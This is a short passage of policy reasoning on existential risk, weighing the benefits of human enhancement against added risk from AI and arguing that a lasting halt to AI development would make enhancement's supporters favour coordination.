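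Enhancement could help against both superintelligence and unknown threats, but it is the measure for which it is hardest to judge whether the overall effect would be good or bad. As with the programme in the opening example, a higher risk from AI could outweigh the gains against pandemics and unforeseen dangers. A lasting halt to AI development would remove most of that added risk, so supporters of enhancement have more reason to support coordination than its direct benefits suggest.
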